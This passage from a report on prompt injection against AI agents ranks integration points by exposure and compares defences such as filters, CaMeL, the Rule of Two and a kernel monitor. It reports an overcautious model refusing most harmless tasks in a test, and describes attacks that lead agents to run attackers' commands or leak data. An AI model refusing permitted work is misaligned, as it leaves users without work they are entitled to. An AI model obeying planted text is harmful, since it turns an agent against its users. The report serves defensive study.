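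In the Chrome case, other extensions in the same browser can also write to the assistant. A list of the assistant's connected systems would include Gmail and Calendar, but probably not a coupon finder or a spelling checker.

Documents and wikis are in the last group because of who can write to them, not because tests have shown them to be safe. A poisoned wiki page may go unread by an agent for weeks, and researchers have hardly measured attacks that work this slowly. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, and only 6.3 per cent of the survey's entries concerned slow-acting threats to groups of agents, the supply of tools and connectors, or the governance of agents. Chu's search also left out most vendor reports and conference talks, which supply most of the cases involving issue trackers and error monitors. Including them might show a smaller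 gap for connectors, but there is no obvious body of vendor research on poisoned wikis either.

Research can also push an integration point too high in the ranking. Security companies test systems where they expect striking results, and a public error key that works at thousands of organisations is an attractive subject. Error monitors may be in the first group partly because Tenet tested them. But their place there doesn't depend on Tenet's success rate, since anyone can confirm that strangers can submit errors and that the agent reading them has a shell.

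### Are internal systems safer?

Internal chat and wikis deserve scrutiny too, though many companies would object to the ranking treating them as dangerous at all. Public systems should still be examined first, because far fewer people can write to the internal ones and the company knows who those people are.

Someone has to steal only one account. Suppose that 500 employees can post in a company's chat, and that each account has a 0.2 per cent chance of theft in a given year. These numbers are invented. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

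1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

One phishing campaign can catch several people at once, so thefts cluster, which lowers the 63 per cent chance that some outsider will have write access to the chat during the year. The thief also has to know that an agent reads the chat, or post in the hope that one does. Even so, a chat with that much exposure to outsiders is hard to describe as internal.

Text from outsiders also reaches systems that the company considers its own without any theft. For example, a support worker pastes a customer's complaint into the team chat, a programmer copies an error message into the wiki, or an agent posts a daily summary of new public issues. When a person copies the text, their name may even make it look more trustworthy.

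Some internal systems hold mostly text written by outsiders. The integrations in AgentRedBench include applicant-tracking systems, which store what job candidates send in, and customer databases, whose notes often quote customers. Dingeto and Leeney treat every integration an agent reads as a channel that outsiders can write to. That goes too far for a page that only two administrators can edit, but it is a safer default than the opposite. The NSA advises treating a tool's output as untrusted even when the company has vetted the tool.

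### False precision

A second objection is that any ranking suggests more precision than the evidence allows, and this is a strong objection to numerical scores. Suppose a company scores each of the four questions from 1 to 3 and multiplies the results. A job like Cline's, which is open to anyone, runs unattended, and has few credentials but shares a cache with the release job, gets 3 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 27. A developer's laptop with an agent that reads error records might get 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9.

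A reviewer who didn't know GitHub's cache rules would give the sorting job 1 for sharing, and the two would tie at 9. That missing fact changes the score by a factor of three, and a reader couldn't spot the error from the score alone. Multiplying also treats a 3 as three times as bad as a 1, which nobody has measured.

Sorting integration points into three groups, with a written reason for each placement, avoids most of these problems. If the reviewer writes "shares nothing with other jobs", a colleague who knows about the cache can correct it. The most important judgement, whether an attacker has any path to the agent, doesn't need a score. The company can check that judgement by planting a harmless instruction in the connected system and seeing whether the agent acts on it. If the agent doesn't, a path may still exist, because a different wording might work.

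The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate. According to the same guidance, current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and capture only part of real conditions. Reversibility is easier to judge and works well as a tie-breaker between paths in the same group. For example, a company can restore a deleted calendar entry from a backup but can't remove a malicious release from every customer's machine.

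### Published lists and government advice

The best-known ranking in this field, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ranks kinds of risk rather than integrations. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released it on 9 December 2025 and says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped write it (OWASP, 2025). The first entry is goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. Tool misuse is second and unexpected code execution is fifth, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

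Agentjacking fits all three of those entries, because the false report redirects the agent, which then misuses its command line to run a stranger's program. The entries would also apply to an attack through a wiki, so a company can't use the list to decide whether to examine Sentry or the wiki first. The categories also overlap in the Amazon Q case. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives it as an example of tool misuse, although the instructions got into the product through its supply chain, which has its own entry.

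The list is more useful for finding connections missing from a company's diagram. It includes poisoned memory and forged messages between agents, so a company that has drawn only its chat, email and issue tracker could use those entries to check whether its agents write to each other or to their own memories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also mention a separate effort to create a standard for scoring AI vulnerabilities, but scores for single flaws would still miss combinations such as AutoJack.

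Government advice comes closer to the path method. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies say that analyzing components separately is insufficient, because risks often come from how the components interact. In one invented scenario from the guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The attack follows the same pattern as AgentCorruption and the Cline case.

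The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the interactions that could cause them. It covers more than a drawing with three kinds of arrow does, including accidents that involve no attacker. It also takes more time and training, so a small company would do better to start with the drawing and save the analysis for its most valuable systems.

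In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that combining autonomy, tool access and operational privileges creates risk. These three factors correspond roughly to unattended runs, code arrows and credentials. They don't cover who can write to the systems an agent reads, which is the difference between Cline's public issue tracker and a private one connected to the same agent.

The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, which helps limit leaks by keeping tools for public data apart from those for health or financial records. But a company that also used these groups to decide what to examine first would put a public issue tracker near the bottom because its contents are already public, even though users can write to it. In the same guidance, the NSA also advises that a privileged system should not blindly accept data from a tool that users can write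 to. To follow both pieces of advice, a company needs to label each system by how secret its contents are and by who can write to it.

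## Which defences break the chain, and what do they cost?

A company can try to stop an attack when an outsider writes the text, when the agent reads it, when the model decides what to do, or when a program runs. Almost every defence also stops some legitimate work. A filter may throw away a useful bug report, and an agent without network access can't install a package it needs.

### Restricting who can write

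With authenticated submission, a system accepts text only from senders who have proved who they are. This keeps out strangers, but not malicious members or attackers who have stolen a member's account. A public project that took reports only from known contributors would also miss reports from many of the people who find its bugs. Some systems, such as Sentry's public error reporting, can't use this defence.

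Narrow, short-lived access tokens limit what a thief can write and for how long. In the Azure DevOps attack, a token that covered only the project under review would have kept the agent out of the other project's pipeline and wiki. Legitimate work across projects would also fail until someone granted access. A short lifetime doesn't help if the agent misuses a token that is still valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

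A company can also pin the versions of its connectors and extensions, so that updates take effect only after someone has reviewed them. This prevents rug pulls by connectors that run on the user's own machine. Even without a review, waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided both the false Cline release, which was live for about eight hours, and the modified Claude Code extension, which was live for about eleven. But waiting also delays security fixes, and a company can't know to speed up an urgent fix if the supplier doesn't announce it, as happened with OpenCode. Verifying that a download matches the publisher's copy takes little effort, but the altered Amazon Q release would have passed that check. None of these measures covers a connector that runs on the supplier's own servers.

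### A filter for tool responses

At the second link, a filter can check each tool response before the agent reads it. AgentRedGuard, which Dingeto and Leeney built alongside their benchmark, is a small text classifier that withholds any response it flags as an attack. They trained it on 660 attack texts and 3,070 harmless ones. It takes about 39 milliseconds per response on an ordinary processor.

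They tested it on scenarios where an attack had worked at least once against the undefended model. With the filter on, attack success fell from between 86 and 88 per cent to between 10 and 11 per cent on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The filter raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses. The researchers describe these responses as real in shape, but they came from simulated integrations, so a company's actual mail and tickets may be harder to filter correctly. The result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7 per cent, at which an agent that reads 200 responses a day would lose about five harmless ones.

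AgentRedGuard detected 99.2 per cent of attacks on four integrations that Dingeto and Leeney had left out of the training data, missing one of 133. A widely used open filter from Meta detected none of these attacks. But when the planted text was in one integration and targeted another, AgentRedGuard's detection rate fell to 88.2 per cent, or about 26 misses in 220.

The likely reason is that the filter reads only the content of a response. It doesn't take into account who wrote the text, what the user asked for, or where the agent will use the information. In an attack within one integration, the text often looks wrong, such as a note in a customer record that redirects mail to an outside address. But a support ticket from a customer that reads "the launch has moved to Friday, please update the plan" looks normal. It does harm only if the agent follows it and changes a project tracker that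 the customer has no right to change. The same sentence from the project manager would be a proper instruction. A filter that ignores origin has to treat both alike, so it either misses the attack or blocks the manager.

Dingeto and Leeney did not test this explanation, and unfamiliar wording may account for part of the drop. They trained the filter only on attacks within single integrations. Its detection rate fell by a similar amount, to 85.5 and 90.0 per cent, when models not used in training wrote the planted text. Telling the filter who wrote each text and which system the agent was about to change would show how much origin matters.

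Filters have also failed against attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate against one filter from 0 to 28 per cent by rewriting the planted text in response to feedback. The AgentRedGuard test replayed texts written without its filter in place, so it doesn't show how well that filter would work against such an attacker.

### Labels that record where text came from

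A label showing who wrote each piece of text would supply some of what the filter lacks, but only if an attacker can't forge it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that forge such labels. In one, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like a second comment, with a maintainer's name on it. GitHub stores this as a single comment, but the model interprets it as two. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as the maintainer's and ran the attacker's command, so the attack went through all four links.

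The researchers then compared forged data with ordinary planted instructions in a simulated office, using GPT-5.2. The ordinary instructions succeeded in 0.2 per cent of 935 cases, and the forged data succeeded in 49.1 per cent of 108 cases. The table shows how well some defences worked against the forged data.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
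| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

Random characters make it hard for an attacker to imitate a genuine field, but they lower the task completion rate by about three points. They did not help when the attacker added a false entry to a list the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a list of transactions. CaMeL keeps its labels in software, outside the text the model reads, so an attacker can't type a false one.

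### Training the model

Training a model to give outside text less authority works well against plain instructions, judging by the 0.2 per cent figure for GPT-5.2. It works much less well against forged data, which contains no strange instruction for the model to refuse.

Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office tasks in a test environment built for prompt-injection research. They suspect that the model recognised the environment and expected an attack. If so, ordinary users would see fewer refusals. A milder form of caution is to ask for clarification before acting. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did this consistently, and suggests training models to do it for sensitive operations.

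Users can make attacks less likely to succeed by naming the action they want. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, they succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time if the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. For requests that named the action, the rates were 43.3 and 63.9 per cent. That model is old, but the reason for the difference still applies. Naming the action gives the agent something to compare outside text against.

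### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that can act and one that can read. If a user asked an agent to email a summary of a customer account to the account's owner, CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the customer database. It writes a short program that fetches the record, finds the owner's address, summarises the record and sends the email.
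2. An interpreter, which is software and not a model, runs the program. It stores the record as a variable, so the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs to make sense of the text, it passes the record to a second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model returns the address and the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, such as a rule that customer data may go only to addresses in the company's directory.

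If an attacker plants an instruction in the record to delete other accounts, it has no effect because the program contains no deletion step. If the attacker replaces the owner's address, the program will use the false address unless the policy in step 4 stops it. The fixed plan therefore determines which actions the agent takes, but the policy is needed to control the data used in them.

A coding agent needs both a plan that attackers can't change and a policy on how it uses outside text. In the agentjacking case, a plan to "run the repair command given in the error report" would have let the attacker choose the command without changing the plan. A policy against running commands from outside text would have stopped that attack, but it would also have blocked every genuine repair command in a bug report.

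### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in a standard benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion.

| Test | Models | Loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial maintenance tasks | Average of five | 21.6 points |
| The same test | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 points |
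| Kashyap and colleagues, command-line tasks | GPT-5.1 | 21.4 points |
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, strict setting | GPT-5.2 | 50 points |

One of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped create CaMeL, while Kashyap and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, yet both groups measured a loss of about 21 points. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of their five models it also reduced completed tasks the most.

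Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected error can look up another file or call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps already in its program. *Learning to Inject* argues that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Debugging, where the next step depends on each error message, would probably suffer more than the office tasks in most of these tests.

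The 50-point loss came from a strict setting that also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value deciding which part of the program runs. In the normal setting, 23.1 per cent of forged-data attacks succeeded. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's creators. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out another weakness, which may be harder to fix. CaMeL's programs use a version of Python, and it is difficult to prove where information flows in such a flexible language.

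### Weaknesses found since

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They built a team with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's message to the messaging agent included the summary, which carried the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated that message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

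Sentry's Seer passed a false fix to Cursor in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that is hidden from the receiving planner. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels. In the industrial tasks, the second channel lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

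An attacker can also exploit choices within a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the fixed-plan design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need branches for what might appear on the screen, and a false button on a web page can lead the agent into a harmful branch without adding a step to the plan. The paper calls this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets limits for each branch in advance and checks web requests and MCP calls against them. This defence blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four benchmarks, or about 98 per cent.

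### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler restriction without rebuilding its agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these in any one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

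An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and private mail can follow the rule by sending only to trusted recipients, or by showing each draft to the user. A research agent that browses the web freely can run in a browser with no saved logins. For a coding agent that changes internal systems, Meta suggests removing untrusted input by filtering everything the agent reads by author, with people reviewing what the filter wrongly excludes. The agent then can't work directly from strangers' bug reports, which is a large part of the job on a public project. Meta gives no figures for how many tasks each choice prevents.

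By this rule, the laptop agent in the agentjacking tests should not have run unsupervised, because it had all three properties. Cline's sorting job is harder to judge, because a reviewer who didn't know about the shared cache could have thought the job lacked sensitive access. Like the path method, the rule depends on knowing everything an agent can reach.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows that a team can break the Rule of Two although each of its agents keeps it, because text moves between them. The paper traces which agents untrusted text can reach, R(U), and which ones private data can reach, R(P). If C is the set of agents that can change something or send data out, the team breaks the rule when

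R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ C ≠ ∅

This check would flag any agent that belongs to all three sets, such as a payment agent that never reads outside mail but receives summaries from an agent that does.

### Limits on the machine

Defences at the fourth link are designed for cases where an attacker has already fooled the model. They restrict what a program can do once the agent starts it.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Work it prevents |
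|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation in a disposable machine | Code reaching the user's own files and programs | Damage through anything shared, such as a build cache | Tasks that need local files or logged-in programs |
| Restricted network access | Downloads from and uploads to unapproved addresses | Theft through an approved service | Web research and installing new packages |
| No credentials in the same environment | Attackers' code copying keys | Harmful requests through a connector that holds its own key | Publishing, deploying and testing against live services |
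| Least privilege | Actions outside the task | Harmful actions inside the task | Anything nobody foresaw when granting permissions |

Blocking outgoing connections by default, as Tenet advises, works against agentjacking only if the list of exceptions is short. A company that approves the whole of npm so that its programmers can work would let the package in again. A private registry of reviewed packages avoids this problem, but someone has to review each package before an agent can use it.

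Network limits also can't distinguish good uses of a permitted service from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if an agent is allowed to send mail, planted text can still make it leak private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can check where the data in that email came from, so it complements a sandbox.

Keeping credentials away from the agent is particularly useful in a build pipeline. The agent can prepare a release on one machine, and a separate job that holds the publishing token can publish it after a person has checked it. Code the agent runs then can't reach the token, as long as the two jobs don't trust the same cache. This arrangement delays each release.

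David C recommends a strict form of least privilege that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that has read a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could, such as post a comment. This rule would have blocked most of the attacks through public systems, but it would also stop the programmer's agent from fixing a bug on her laptop after reading a public report of it, unless a second agent made the fix without seeing the stranger's text.

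### A defence in the kernel

In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues presented Argus, which enforces limits in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or send data, no matter what wording led the agent to start it. A company can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

Argus records the user's request as the user enters it, and lists the files and network addresses that the request names. Text that the agent reads later can't add to this list. The agent's programs may read most files and edit those in the project folder. If they try to send data to an unlisted address or change files outside that folder, Argus pauses them and a separate model judges whether the action fits the request. Argus also marks any program that reads a credential, and extends the mark to programs that receive data from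 it.

If Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible. The agent receives an error and can look for another way to finish the task. After ten rejections, Argus ends the session.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
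| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1 per cent of attacks failed with Argus running. This includes attacks that the model refused by itself, so the average fall in attack success, 28.6 points, is a better measure of what Argus added. Task completion fell by only 0.7 points with Argus.

The overall figure for GPT-5.1 slightly understates how often attacks succeeded. The results for each type of attack show that it includes 15 attempts to disable Argus, all of which failed, while the totals for the other three models leave these attempts out. Without them, attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 44.1 per cent of the time.

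Argus worked best against attacks that were most visible to the operating system. In the 15 scenarios that tried to make the agent run an attacker's command, it cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 from 100 per cent to zero. The other models refused all or nearly all of these attacks without Argus, so the evidence that it prevents code execution rests on one model. It was least effective when an attack looked like ordinary work. When attackers planted search results to make GPT-5.1 leak information, 80 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

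Kashyap and colleagues also ran CaMeL on GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8 per cent of attacks, against 61.1 per cent for Argus. The difference is eight scenarios out of 126, which could be chance. The difference in completed tasks is much clearer, with 77.0 per cent for CaMeL and 98.2 per cent for Argus.

Judging by its design, Argus would probably miss some of the attacks in the earlier cases. It lets an agent edit files in the project folder, so planted text could still get the agent to change a build script that a colleague runs later. If the company had approved a public package registry, the agent could download a malicious package and run it. Argus might then stop the package from sending out credentials, but the attacker's code would already have run. Argus also can't follow an attack from one agent to another, and it works only on Linux, while many programmers use Macs or Windows machines.

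### Human approval

A person who has to approve each risky action can catch an unfamiliar package, a strange recipient or an unplanned release. But nobody is there to approve actions during an unattended run, and a user who sees many prompts may approve them without reading. In the forged-comment attack, the agent presented the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix, so even a careful user could have approved it. Approval works best for a few serious actions, such as publishing a release, where the person can check the facts without relying on the agent's account.

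### Can better models solve the problem?

Security specialists disagree about whether all these barriers will remain necessary. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. He advises companies to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model, and to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk. Meta also calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness", but it presents the Rule of Two as a measure to use until models can reliably detect and refuse such attacks.

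Detailed arguments for the opposing view are harder to find. A commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), says that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed, but it doesn't name them. The best argument for that view is the test results. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, and Opus 4.7 refused every command-execution attack in Kashyap and colleagues' test without Argus. A model also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, since companies manage the risk of employing people who sometimes fall for fraud.

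These results show that developers have made great progress against planted instructions, but they are weaker evidence that the wider problem is nearly solved. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might have succeeded. GPT-5.2 resisted almost all planted instructions but accepted forged data about half the time. Newer models may be better at spotting forgeries, but a false statement under a convincing name can show no sign of being forged. The model would have to check the claim against another source, and sometimes there isn't one.

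For code execution, the case for containment is stronger still, because attacks through a malicious connector or extension can bypass the model. That doesn't mean every agent needs the most expensive barrier. Suppose that a completed task is worth $5, that one task in 10,000 involves poisoned text, and that the model acts on such text 1 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. If a successful attack costs $1 million, the expected loss per task is:

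0.0001 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $1

If CaMeL prevents every attack but loses 13.4 per cent of tasks, at a cost of 67 cents per task, it is worth using when the expected loss from attacks is more than 67 cents per task. If an attack costs only $100,000, the expected loss is 10 cents per task and CaMeL costs more than it saves. CaMeL is therefore easier to justify for a job that can publish software to thousands of customers than for an assistant that sorts public bug reports on an isolated machine.

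Containment can also reduce an agent's performance less when the underlying model is better. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost fewer tasks under CaMeL than the weaker models did, probably because their plans allow for more of what might happen. A company that adopts a stronger model may therefore be able to use a restriction that would have made its previous agent too unreliable.
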